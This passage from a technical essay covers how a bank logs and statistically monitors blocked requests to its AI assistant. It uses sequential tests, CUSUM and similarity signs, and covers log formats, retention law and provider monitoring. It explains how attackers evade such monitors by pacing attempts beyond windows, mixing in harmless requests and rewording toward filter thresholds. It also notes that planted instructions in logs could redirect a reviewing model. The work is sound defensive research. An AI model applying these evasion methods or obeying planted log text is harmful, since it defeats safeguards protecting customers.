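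Running the model on every blocked request would be expensive, so the bank might run it on a random sample. If the filter blocks 10,000 requests a day, a 5 per cent sample contains 500. If the model refuses 350 of those, the bank can estimate that the model would have refused 70 per cent of all the blocked requests, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

That sample is good for studying the filter but nearly useless for studying an attacker. If the bank samples requests independently, the chance of including all three early blocks in the example is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The bank would do better to sample 5 per cent of linked groups and shadow every early block in each. The extra work is about the same on average, but the chance of a complete record for this customer rises to 1 in 20. The estimate of the overall refusal rate becomes less precise, because requests from one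 account tend to resemble each other.

The bank could also shadow every account after its second block, since fuller records are most likely to be useful there. Each row should then record which rule selected it, because an analyst who mixed these accounts with the random sample would overestimate how hostile the average blocked request is.

Swanda and colleagues use shadow runs to test new versions of a filter before customers depend on them, but a similar system could run the skipped controls. Some services may already have part of the missing evidence. NVIDIA's toolkit has fields for a "speculative" mode, including whether the model's generation or the input checks finished first and which check rejected the request first. If the model finishes before the filter blocks the request, the bank has the model's response without a second run.

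### Order, tampering and hostile text

Each request's record needs both the time the request arrived and the time the user received the result, because an attacker can learn from a result only if it reaches them before they send the next request. If a script sends twenty variations in the same second, before any results come back, none of them can be a response to a block on another.

Controls often run on separate machines whose clocks differ. If the tool check's clock is two seconds fast and requests arrive every second, sorting rows by time will match some blocks to the wrong requests. The gateway that first receives each request can give it a sequence number, which every control then copies into its rows. A step number can similarly show the order of the controls' rows within one request. The team then needs timestamps only to measure delays and gaps.

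An attacker who breaks into the system may try to delete the evidence. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each row n gets a fingerprint h_n = H(h_(n−1), r_n), where r_n is the row's content, h_(n−1) is the previous row's fingerprint and H is the hash function. Changing row 3 changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute the fingerprints or cut off the latest rows, so the bank should regularly copy the newest fingerprint to a separate system that the intruder can't reach. The chain can't show that a row was accurate when the control wrote it.

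Hash chains can conflict with privacy rules, because deleting a customer's text from a row breaks the chain. The bank can store the text separately and include only its keyed hash in the chained row, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact.

The text in a log is also dangerous, because attackers wrote much of it. A line break in a message can create what looks like a new log entry, and web code in a message may run when an analyst opens it in a browser-based dashboard. A language model that reviews the log may follow instructions an attacker planted there. Logging software should escape special characters and keep user text in a separate, clearly marked field. The reason field needs the same care if a language model writes it, because an explanation for a block can quote the attacker. The model reviewing the log should have no tools that could do damage if it followed a hostile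 instruction.

### What existing formats provide

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing requests through software, already handles much of the identification and timing. It records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and usually a parent operation, so the rows from all four controls can belong to one trace. OpenTelemetry's attributes for generative AI include a conversation identifier and a free-text explanation for a score.

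According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 of these conventions introduced an event for evaluations, which would be a natural place to record a control's verdict. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval.

The conventions are still changing. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and replaced the separate events for each chat message with three combined fields, because those events were hard to search. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is marked "Development" and states that software built on version 1.36 or earlier should not switch versions by default. Two applications at the same bank may therefore use different names for the same field, and a detection rule that searches for only one name will miss the other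 application's requests without producing an error.

Some vendors have added fields for controls. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has fields for the policy's name and version, the type of decision, and the risk's category, score and severity. Only the category and severity are required, so a product can follow the format and still omit the score and version needed to tell a changed request from a changed control. Microsoft also records the checked text only if the operator turns this on, which is sensible for privacy but easy to overlook until investigators need the text. NVIDIA's records have fields for a check's name and type, its reason, and whether it stopped the request.

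Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, can return details of what its guardrails found, but its content filters report confidence only as none, low, medium or high. Such a filter would probably put the bank's scores of 0.97 and 0.91 in the same band, so an attacker's steady progress would show up as one or two jumps.

Bedrock's logs can also reveal requests that no guardrail checked. Elastic's ready-made rule *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* alerts when one user makes more than five calls without a guardrail identifier. The user may be bypassing the guardrail, though Elastic tells analysts to check first whether they are testing a new deployment. The rule's description mentions a one-minute window, but its query counts each user's calls across the full hour it searches, so six unguarded calls over fifty minutes could trigger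 it.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework is a shared format for security events of all kinds. It can record who acted, which product reported the event and whether that product allowed or denied the action, so it is useful for combining the bank's AI logs with records of logins and payments. The bank would still need to decide where to put details such as the source of retrieved text. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce their risk. It recommends logging a deployed model's inputs and outputs and provides standard labels for attacks, two of which appear on Elastic's rule. It doesn't define a row format, so a team would use ATLAS to label a suspected attack and one of the other formats to store the evidence.

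### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed it, according to the National Law Review. Annex III includes credit assessment, so the rule would probably cover a bank's system for deciding loan applications but not an assistant that only answers questions about payments.

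Article 12 leaves the contents of the log fairly open. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article has no general requirement to record scores, thresholds or allowed requests. Its only detailed list of fields is for certain biometric identification systems, and it requires the input data only for searches that found a match.

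Technical standards may later add more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and that a related European standard had gone out for comment. The European standard is planned for publication in May 2027, about six months before the first deadline (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*).

Article 19 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Organisations that use such systems have the same six-month minimum under Article 26(6), according to Security Boulevard (2026). Financial institutions that provide high-risk systems must also keep the logs with the documents that financial-services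 law requires.

### How long is long enough?

Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a day, each with a 2 per cent chance of success. By the earlier calculation, the chance of at least one success over a hundred days is about 87 per cent. A monitor with a seven-day window never sees more than seven of those attempts at once, so if it flags accounts after ten blocks, it will never flag this one. A monitor with the same threshold and a 30-day window could flag it on day 10, when the attacker has had about an 18 per cent chance of getting through.

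If an attacker waits longer than the window between attempts, the history is always empty when the next request arrives, so the control is effectively stateless. The bank can't discover this problem by measuring how long past campaigns lasted, because if it keeps only seven days of records, no recorded campaign can appear to last longer than seven days.

The fields don't all need the same retention period. Request text is the most revealing part of the log, so the bank might delete it after 30 days and keep the verdict rows for six months. After that, it could keep a small summary for each linked group, such as a running count that goes up by one at each block and halves every 30 days. The count would settle at about 44 for someone blocked once a day and about 2 for someone blocked once a month. The monitor would need to store only the count and the date of its last update, but it could no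 longer compare the wording of old requests.

Data-protection law limits what each control may log and how long the log may be kept. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as necessary, and a company may not keep the data longer than its purpose requires. Keyed hashes of account numbers are still personal data as long as the bank can link them to customers. A bank that wants to keep verdicts for a year should therefore be able to justify that period by the slow campaigns it expects to catch, and it should limit who can read the log.

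### When the model's provider keeps nothing

The bank's log is separate from whatever its model provider keeps. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider discards requests and replies once it has answered. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the company's older version of this arrangement. The bank can still keep its own log, but the provider has little history for a stateful monitor to use.

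The provider may still keep some data under such agreements. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and when its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. This helps with attacks that trigger a classifier. But if an attacker splits a task into pieces that each look harmless, the text of those pieces is deleted before anyone has a reason to connect them.

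In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5. Its September announcement of an alternative, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, explains that catching misuse spread over many sessions and accounts requires stored data. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, couldn't easily accept the rule.

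The alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a company keep the data in its own cloud storage while automated systems search it for patterns across requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reported the start of a public beta in November. Customers can encrypt the data with their own keys, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. OpenAI announced a similar option for customer-held data in August, according to The Stack.

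When the monitoring finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can retrieve the case or send it to the system that collects the team's other alerts. More staff can safely handle the case without the text, but someone still has to open the stored conversation to check whether the alert is right. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to staff this queue of alerts themselves.

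In its announcement, Anthropic describes the monitor's history as a "rolling window" but doesn't give the window's length, so a customer can't tell from the announcement how slowly an attacker would have to work to avoid detection. Anthropic also doesn't give the monitor's false-positive rate there, or the share of attack campaigns it detects.

For the bank, the service would cover only part of the evening's events. The bank's own input filter blocked requests 1 to 3 before they reached the model, so the data sent to the monitor would begin with request 4, the milder wording that got past the filter. The bank could supply a record of the three earlier blocks only from its own decision log.

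## How many blocks separate an attacker from an unlucky user?

The simplest detectors count blocks. Elastic's ready-made rule *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* searches the past hour of logs every ten minutes and raises an alert if one user has more than one guardrail violation. Datadog's *Data exfiltration attempts* raises an alert when attempts to extract data are repeatedly blocked within a short time, and gives the alert a higher severity if the attempts also used planted instructions.

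Rules like these are easy to run and explain, and they catch simple repetition, but they often flag honest people who use a service heavily. Suppose the bank's controls block 2 per cent of an honest customer's requests, at random. A customer who sends ten requests in an hour has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least two blocks. The chance rises to 26 per cent for 50 requests and 60 per cent for 100. Even with only ten requests per conversation, the bank's 50,000 daily conversations would produce about 800 false alerts. Elastic lists users' misunderstandings and overly strict policies as causes of false alerts.

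A more elaborate score can have the same problem. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which studies attackers who copy a model by querying it at length, warns that a false-alarm rate per query can understate the risk for heavy honest users. Its detector raises a session's suspicion score slightly with each query. An honest user can score at most 0.57 in 50 queries, just under the alarm level of 0.60. By the same formula, the worst case reaches 0.60 at the 72nd query, so an honest user who works with the model all day could set off the alarm.

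An attacker who is blocked once every 61 minutes never has two blocks inside Elastic's one-hour window. A day-long window would catch this attacker, but also many more honest customers. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, found that ordinary office computers contacted a new destination every 39 seconds on average, yet about 40 per cent of the gaps were shorter than a second. Honest activity comes in bursts, so its measured rate depends heavily on the length of the window. Their solution was to decide once the evidence was strong enough, rather than after a fixed time.

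### A test borrowed from port scanning

Intruders often begin with a port scan, trying many addresses on a network to find machines that will answer. Most of these attempts fail because there is no machine at the address or it doesn't run the right service. Legitimate users usually know which machine they want, so their connections fail less often. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) presents a detector based on this difference, in which a failed connection corresponds to a blocked request.

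The detector uses a sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Let p be the chance that the controls block an honest user's request, and q the chance that they block an attacker's. The test tracks a likelihood ratio Λ for each account, which is how many times more likely the account's record would be if it belonged to an attacker than to an honest user. Λ starts at 1. Each blocked request multiplies it by q/p, and each allowed request multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The test flags the account if Λ reaches an upper boundary, clears it if Λ falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues with the next request.

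The team sets the boundaries from the error rates it will accept. Let β be the share of attackers the test should detect, and α the share of honest users it may wrongly flag. If the upper boundary is A, an attacker is at least A times as likely as an honest user to produce any given record that ends in a flag. Summing over those records, an attacker is at least A times as likely to be flagged. Setting A to β/α therefore keeps the false-positive rate per user below α/β, which is barely more than α. Similar reasoning gives (1 − β)/(1 − α) for the lower boundary. Neither boundary depends on p or q, which affect only how quickly an account reaches one.

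For port scans, Jung and colleagues assumed that honest machines fail 20 per cent of the time and scanners 80 per cent, so a failure multiplies Λ by 4 and a success divides it by 4. They aimed for 99 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms, so the upper boundary is 99. Three failures in a row raise Λ to 64 and a fourth raises it to 256, so the test can flag a machine at its fourth attempt at the earliest.

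The test ran on a day's traffic at each of two research laboratories. The larger laboratory received 15.6 million connections from about 191,000 outside machines, and the smaller received 161,000 from about 29,500. The test caught all 129 scanners that the sites' own software had identified, after they had tried an average of 4.0 addresses at the larger site and 4.3 at the smaller. Among harmless machines that tried at least four addresses, it wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 at the larger site and none of 96 at the smaller. Most of the 33 were web crawlers, which do try many addresses, or proxies, which pass on many people's traffic from one address.

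The counting rules were slower. At the larger site, the existing software had a threshold of 20 addresses and needed about 21 on average. The default rule in Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, looks for five addresses within 60 seconds. It needed 14 on average, and 38.5 per cent of its alerts were false.

The comparison probably makes the sequential test look better than it is. Nobody had a reliable list of the quieter scanners, so Jung and colleagues labelled machines as suspects if at least 80 per cent of their connections failed. They then tested a method that looks for failed connections, and they admit that the argument is "nearly circular". The 129 scanners are better evidence, because different software had identified them.

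Seven years later, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, ran the test on two university networks. One was an open network where people connected their own machines and turned them off again, so an honest visitor could fail to reach a service that had worked the day before. Across ten settings of the test, between 19 and 50 per cent of the machines it flagged on this network were false alarms, and the setting that produced the 19 per cent flagged only 57 machines. On the other, more tightly controlled network, the figure was below 1 per cent.

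Alsaleh and van Oorschot kept a list of recently available services and ignored failures to reach them. When the list covered the past week, this removed 77 per cent of the open network's false alarms on average. A new filter release could cause the same trouble at the bank by blocking a question that customers ask every morning. Until someone has checked the release, the team could ignore blocks on questions that the controls allowed last week. It could also update p. If the release raises honest customers' block rate from 2 to 6 per cent, each block provides only a third as much evidence of an attack as before.

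### Three blocks at the bank

Suppose the bank's controls block 2 per cent of honest customers' requests and 60 per cent of an attacker's. The 2 per cent is plausible. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5 per cent of responses in LMSYS and fewer than 1 per cent in WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. The bank would have to measure its own rate, which would also include blocks by its other controls. The 60 per cent is an assumption, and the number of blocks needed to tell an attacker from an unlucky customer depends heavily on it.

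A block now multiplies Λ by 0.60/0.02, or 30, and an allow multiplies it by 0.40/0.98, or 0.408. Cancelling one block takes almost four allows. If the bank wants to detect 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flag no more than 0.01 per cent of honest customers, the upper boundary is 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900.

The example account's score rises from 1 to 30, then 900, then 27,000 as the input filter blocks its first three requests. The test flags the account at the third request, at 19:06, before any message has reached the model. If blocks on honest customers were independent, eight in a million honest customers would have their first three requests blocked.

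### When one user in 100,000 is an attacker

Λ doesn't account for how rare attackers are. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying Λ by the odds, before any evidence, that a user is an attacker. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, those odds are 1 to 99,999. After three blocks they become 27,000 to 99,999, and the probability that the flagged customer is an attacker is only 21 per cent. After a fourth block the odds are about 8 to 1 and the probability is 89 per cent. An account with three blocks and one allow would also cross the boundary, with Λ at about 11,000, but the probability would be only 10 per cent.

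Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for a small computer site. The site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records, so one record in 50,000 is hostile. If a detector catches every hostile record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, 66 per cent of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 per cent of hostile records, that share falls to 58 per cent. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are real, even if it catches every hostile record. When attacks are this rare, catching more of them therefore does little to raise the share of alarms that are real. Axelsson thought, based on research in industrial control rooms, that staff would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false.

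The bank can account for the base rate by raising the boundary from 9,900 to 100,000. On these assumptions, every flag would then be at least as likely to be right as wrong, and the example account would need one more block to be flagged. Waiting can also be the better policy more generally. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* modelled how long to wait before acting on a signal when hackers are rare. In its simulations, a simple waiting-time policy did better than acting after a fixed number of signals or on Bayes' rule alone.

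Even the 89 per cent figure is correct only if attackers are the only people who are blocked often. Curious testers may be blocked just as often, and the test can't distinguish them from attackers because it uses only how often people are blocked. If one customer in 1,000 tests the assistant for fun and is blocked as often as a thief, testers outnumber thieves by 100 to 1, and no more than about 1 per cent of flags can correctly identify a thief.

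### When the attacker gets blocked less often

An attacker who learns from blocks won't keep being blocked 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the rate falls to 10 per cent, still five times that of an honest customer. Nine requests in ten now pass, and each pass cuts Λ by more than half. Even with the occasional block, Λ falls by an average of 37 per cent per request, so the test will usually clear this attacker after about ten requests. With a test tuned to 60 per cent, Λ falls on average whenever the attacker's block rate is below 21 per cent, so further requests make the attacker look more innocent.

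The bank could tune the test to a block rate of 10 per cent instead. A block then multiplies Λ by only 5 and an allow by 0.918. For an attacker blocked at this rate, ln Λ rises by an average of 0.084 per request and must rise by 9.2 to reach the boundary, which takes about 109 requests. The table gives the results for other block rates, with the test tuned to each one.

| Attacker's block rate | Average requests before a flag | Requests that pass in that time |
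|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 or 6 | 2 |
| 30% | 16 | 11 |
| 10% | 109 | 98 |
| 5% | 565 | 537 |

If the controls block 10 per cent of an attacker's requests, almost a hundred get through before the attacker is flagged, and one of them may be enough for the attack to succeed.

The bank doesn't know the attacker's block rate in advance, but it can run the test for several rates and average the results. Suppose it gives equal weight to 60 and 10 per cent. Three blocks give 27,000 at 60 per cent and 125 at 10 per cent. The average is about 13,560, so the example account is still flagged at the third request. Flagging an attacker who is blocked 10 per cent of the time takes about 117 requests, only slightly more than the 109 needed when the test uses 10 per cent alone. The limit on false alarms still holds.

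*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a more general version for monitors that count an AI system's safety violations and permanently withdraw its permission to operate. If the monitor is tuned to a single violation rate, a steady attack at another rate can cause excess violations in proportion to the number of tasks. A monitor that combines many rates keeps the excess to roughly the square root of that number. Singh also tested this combined monitor against a hostile controller that had access to its rule and running score. Violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though the system also carried out fewer tasks because the monitor had stopped it.

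### Accounts that turn hostile later

The test as described can stop too soon. Six allowed requests in a row bring Λ below the lower boundary of 0.01, and the test permanently clears the account. It would then miss a thief who had taken over a customer's cleared account or asked six ordinary questions first. Five ordinary questions don't clear the account, but they lower Λ to 0.011, and the test then needs five blocks in a row instead of three to flag the account.

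Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, faced this problem with office computers that behaved normally until a worm infected them. Their idea was to start a new test at every event and work backwards from the most recent one, so that old good behaviour couldn't hide an infection. They proved that a single running number gives the same result:

Λ_n = max(1, Λ_(n−1) × φ_n)

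Here φ_n is the multiplier for the latest event, which in the bank's case is 30 for a block and 0.408 for an allow. Λ can no longer fall below 1, so a long history of allowed requests can't offset later blocks, and three blocks in a row always trigger a flag. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a running sum that can't fall below zero. Statisticians call this cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, and have used it since the 1950s to find when a process changes.

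The change weakens the guarantee on false alarms. The original test flagged at most about one honest customer in 9,900, however long it ran. CUSUM in effect restarts each time Λ returns to 1, and each restart has up to a 1 in 9,900 chance of ending in a false alarm, so an honest customer who keeps using the service will eventually trigger one. The average wait for a false alarm is at least 9,900 requests, so a bank handling 500,000 requests a day could get up to about 50 false alarms in that time. Raising the boundary to 500,000 would reduce that to at most one a day, and four blocks in a row would still trigger a flag.

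CUSUM also works with scores instead of verdicts. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to detect attacks that build up over a conversation. A small network gives each turn a risk score based on the internal activity of an open model. The detector converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. When the total is high but inconclusive, the detector also simulates several possible next turns. On three collections of attacks, it raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied. Filters that judged each turn separately raised it too late, up to 0.89 turns after the model complied.

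Between 6.6 and 8 per cent of harmless conversations triggered false alarms. At 50,000 conversations a day, even the lower rate would mean 3,300 false alarms. Yan and colleagues chose harmless conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which made the two harder than usual to tell apart, so a bank's ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms.

### How quickly should old blocks fade?

A CUSUM score falls only when a request is allowed, so a customer who is blocked and then sends nothing else keeps the raised score. A team may therefore want scores to fall with time as well. Bro, the monitoring software that both laboratories used, does this crudely for the port-scan test by deleting a machine's score after 30 minutes without an update. Alsaleh and van Oorschot extended the limit to a day to catch slower scanners.

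A half-life discounts old blocks more smoothly than a deadline does, but it has to suit the attacker's pace. On a logarithmic scale, each block adds 3.4 to the score, and the boundary is 9.2. If an attacker gets one block a day and sends nothing else, the score levels off at 6.8, below the boundary, when the half-life is one day, but crosses the boundary on the fifth day when the half-life is two days.

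Harmless requests are a worse problem than time because each one lowers the attacker's score. Jung and colleagues pointed out that a scanner could mix in connections to servers already known to answer, and suggested giving less weight to successes that don't fit the usual pattern of honest visitors. An allowed request is evidence of innocence only if an attacker is less likely than an honest customer to send it. If both are equally likely to ask the bank for branch opening hours, the correct multiplier for that request is 1, not 0.408, and the score shouldn't change.

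### Giving each control its own weight

So far every block has counted the same, but some controls rarely block honest people. The next table uses invented numbers to split the bank's assumed 2 and 60 per cent by the control that stopped the request.

| How the request ended | Honest customers | Attackers | Λ multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocked it | 1.4% | 35% | 25 |
| Model refused | 0.5% | 15% | 30 |
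| Tool check blocked a call | 0.02% | 8% | 400 |
| Output filter blocked the reply | 0.08% | 2% | 25 |
| Every control allowed it | 98% | 40% | 0.408 |

With these weights, two blocked tool calls raise Λ to 160,000 and trigger a flag, while it takes three blocks by the input filter to trigger one. The bank can estimate the honest column well, because even 0.02 per cent of 500,000 daily requests is 100 events. It has to estimate the attacker column from known attacks and its own tests, which are few and may not resemble the next attack. If the true multiplier for a blocked tool call were 40, two of them would raise Λ to only 1,600, well below the boundary.

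The same method can use the input filter's scores. Suppose 10 per cent of attackers' requests and 2 per cent of honest users' requests are near misses, meaning they pass the filter with a score close to the blocking threshold. Each near miss should then multiply Λ by 5.

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging scores over a conversation fails. If every turn scores 0.5 and the alarm level is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation runs and never reaches the alarm level. Corll's formula instead starts from the highest score of any turn, then adds 0.45 times the share of suspicious turns and 0.15 for each extra category of suspicious phrase. It adds more for rising scores and near-repeats. Under this formula, four turns at 0.5 give 0.95. It detected 90.8 per cent of 588 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 10,066 harmless ones.

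Corll assembled nearly all of those attacks from single prompts, so real ones may look different. The formula detected none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attacks used innocent language. Apart from the bonuses, the score depends on the share of suspicious turns rather than their number, so four out of four scores the same as forty out of forty, and harmless turns lower the score. With a likelihood ratio, the forty would count as much stronger evidence.

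### Honest people get blocked twice

All the calculations so far multiply one ratio per request, which is valid only if each block is independent of the last. This assumption is the test's main weakness in an AI application. If a filter wrongly blocks an honest customer's question, the customer will probably ask it again in similar words, and the filter will probably block it again.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) measured such retries among people who used chatbots to write stories. When a model refused a sensitive prompt, 17 per cent of the next prompts were resends of essentially the same text, compared with 8 per cent after a response that wasn't a refusal. For the average user, about 36 per cent of the resends got past the refusal, so about 64 per cent failed again. People who retried both in the same conversation and in a new one succeeded about four times as often in the new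 one, which suggests that successive refusals within a conversation are especially closely linked. Many of these users wanted explicit stories, which most bank customers don't, but the chance of a second block after a first was far higher than 2 per cent.

Suppose an honest customer has a 2 per cent chance of a block after a request that passed, but a 40 per cent chance after a block. The chance of starting with three blocks is then 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.32 per cent. Among a million honest customers, that is 3,200 people, compared with eight if every request had an independent 2 per cent chance of a block. If each attacker request still has a 60 per cent chance of being blocked, an attacker is only 67.5 times as likely as an honest customer to start with three blocks, down from 27,000 times under independence. With one attacker in 100,000 users, about one in 1,500 users flagged this way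 would be an attacker.

Differences between customers cause a milder version of the same problem. If one honest customer in 1,000 asks about fraud for work and has 20 per cent of their requests blocked, then eight in every million customers will both do this work and have their first three requests blocked. These customers alone would double the number of false flags expected if blocks were independent.

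Jung and colleagues knew that dependence invalidates the simple multiplication, and their detector avoids the most obvious case by counting only the first attempt at each address. The bank could likewise count all retries of one question as a single event, if it can recognise them. Alternatively, it could make each multiplier depend on the previous verdict. With the figures above, a block after an allow still multiplies Λ by 30, but a block after a block multiplies it by only 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and an allow after a block by 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

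Under this corrected test, three blocks with an allowed request between each one and the next score 12,000 and trigger a flag, because an honest customer would have to have a separate accident each time. Three blocks in a row score only 67.5. In the example account, seven of the eight requests failed, but five of the failures came in one unbroken run, so the account ends the evening at about 4,560, less than half the score needed for a flag.

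## Which patterns show learning rather than repeated failure?

The corrected test, which didn't flag the example account, uses only verdicts. An account that sends the same message seven times could get the same seven verdicts as one that changes the message every time. To recognise learning, a monitor has to measure how each request differs from the one before and whether that difference depends on the previous verdict.

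The table lists six signs that a monitor could measure. Its last column describes a customer whose innocent question the input filter blocked by mistake.

| Sign | How to measure it | In the bank's example log | In the honest customer's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each request stays close to the last | Share of words in common, and similarity of embeddings | Needs the stored text or embeddings | Yes |
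| Scores fall towards the threshold | Share of request pairs in which the later one scores lower | 26 of 28 pairs | Usually |
| Blocks move to later controls | Position of the control that stopped each failed request | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | Rarely |
| Changes are bigger after a block than after an allow | Average distance to the next request after each verdict | Only one allow, so too few to compare | Yes |
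| A harmless request serves as a check | A low-scoring request on another subject between two blocked attempts at one goal | Request 6, perhaps | Sometimes |
| The account returns to the goal after a pause | Similarity to the last blocked request before the gap | No gap longer than six minutes | Sometimes |

Request 6 shows how weak some of these signs are. An attacker might ask about branch opening hours to find out whether the account still works, but a customer whose app has just failed five times also has an obvious reason to ask.

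### Wording, scores and depth in the bank's log

The simplest measure of similarity in wording divides the number of distinct words two messages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction (2025)* gives a real example of an ordinary user who asked for prompts for designing phone wallpaper, got an answer, then sent the same request again with only the word "Best" added. The two messages share 11 of 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.92. No control had blocked anything. Near-repeats are common even among people who have nothing to get around.

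Measuring closeness in meaning requires embeddings. A monitor usually compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated texts. This measure is most useful alongside closeness in wording. A pair that is close in both is probably a resend, while a pair that is close in meaning but far apart in wording is a rewording. The table of the bank's log shows neither text nor embeddings, but the full rows include each tool call's arguments. If the calls in requests 5 and 7 both name account 4471, the two requests have the same goal, even if their wording differs.

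The input filter's first four scores were 0.97, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.46. Treating each score as the probability that the request is hostile gives odds of about 32, 10, 2.8 and 0.85 to 1. Each request after the first cut the odds by a factor of between 3.2 and 3.6, so progress was steady from the start. The raw scores fell by increasing amounts (0.06, 0.17 and 0.28), but much of that increase comes from the scale, which leaves little room near 1. A rule that looked for large drops in the raw score would have missed the first step.

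Four different scores can come in 24 orders, so a random sequence would fall at every step one time in 24. That is far too often for the test to be useful. If the bank applied it only to the first four requests of each of its 50,000 daily conversations, about 2,080 would pass by chance. The pattern over the full evening is much rarer by chance. The eight scores make 28 pairs, and the later score is lower in 26 of them. Only 35 of the 40,320 possible orders have at least 26 such pairs, or about one in 1,150.

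The seven failed requests also got further through the controls over time. The input filter stopped the first three, the model stopped the fourth, the tool check stopped the next two and the output filter stopped the last. These seven results can come in 420 orders, and only one never moves back to an earlier control. Multiplying 1 in 420 by the figure for scores would count some of the evidence twice, because a request can reach the model only if the filter scores it below 0.50. Once the three filter blocks have come first, the other four results can come in 12 orders, so 1 in 12 is a fairer measure of the evidence that depth adds to the scores.

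### How honest and hostile rephrasing differ

These calculations compare the log with pure chance, but a better comparison is with an honest person trying to get an answer. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied how people react to refusals. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer nearly the same prompt in another. Differences in what the two users do next are therefore probably due to the refusal. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation collection with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. An account that continues after a block is therefore already slightly unusual.

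The reaction was different among people who used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and opened with prompts that a moderation system rated as at least slightly risky. After a refusal, 78 per cent of their non-empty messages repeated or escalated the request. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3 per cent of those messages, compared with 4.6 per cent of messages after the model had complied. This is evidence that blocks change what some people send next. But the ratio of nearly four compares messages after refusals with messages after compliance, not attackers with honest users, so the bank couldn't use it as a multiplier in the sequential test.

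People in the same group also often just tried again. Forty-one per cent of their messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model generate another reply. The extra persistence came largely from people who appeared repeatedly in the data, and Kireyev leaves open whether they were determined or deliberately probing. Both collections attract enthusiasts and testers, so a bank's customers would probably behave differently.

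Honest people who do rephrase are likely to lower their scores. *Useless but Safe? (2026)* tests whether chatbots recover after refusing harmless questions, using a language model to simulate the honest users. One instruction tells the simulated user to make the question sound safer and more legitimate, using details of their real situation. Attackers want their requests to sound that way too. Suppose 80 per cent of honest retries and 90 per cent of hostile ones score lower than the request before. Each fall then multiplies the likelihood ratio Λ by only 1.125, and six falls in a row only roughly double it. The seven failed requests in the bank's log contain six such falls, which would be poor evidence of an attack even though the pattern is very unlikely by chance.

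Honest customers and attackers differ most clearly after their new wording gets past the filter. An honest customer's question was acceptable all along, so the later controls should allow it, and the customer gets an answer and moves on to something else. An attacker still wants a stranger's payments, which is what the tool check evaluates. When scores fall over several attempts, blocks by later controls suggest that the filter was right, and an answer suggests that it was wrong.

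Added details can help as well. The customer whose mother lost £400 might give the amount and date when she asks again, which may let the bank find the payment. Her details come from one real event, so they should stay the same across attempts. An attacker's story is easier to change. TEMP.Zagros, for example, sometimes told Gemini it was a student and at other times said it was writing an article. A monitor could therefore compare a user's explanations with one another and with the bank's records, although a careful attacker will keep to one story.

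### What image classifiers taught

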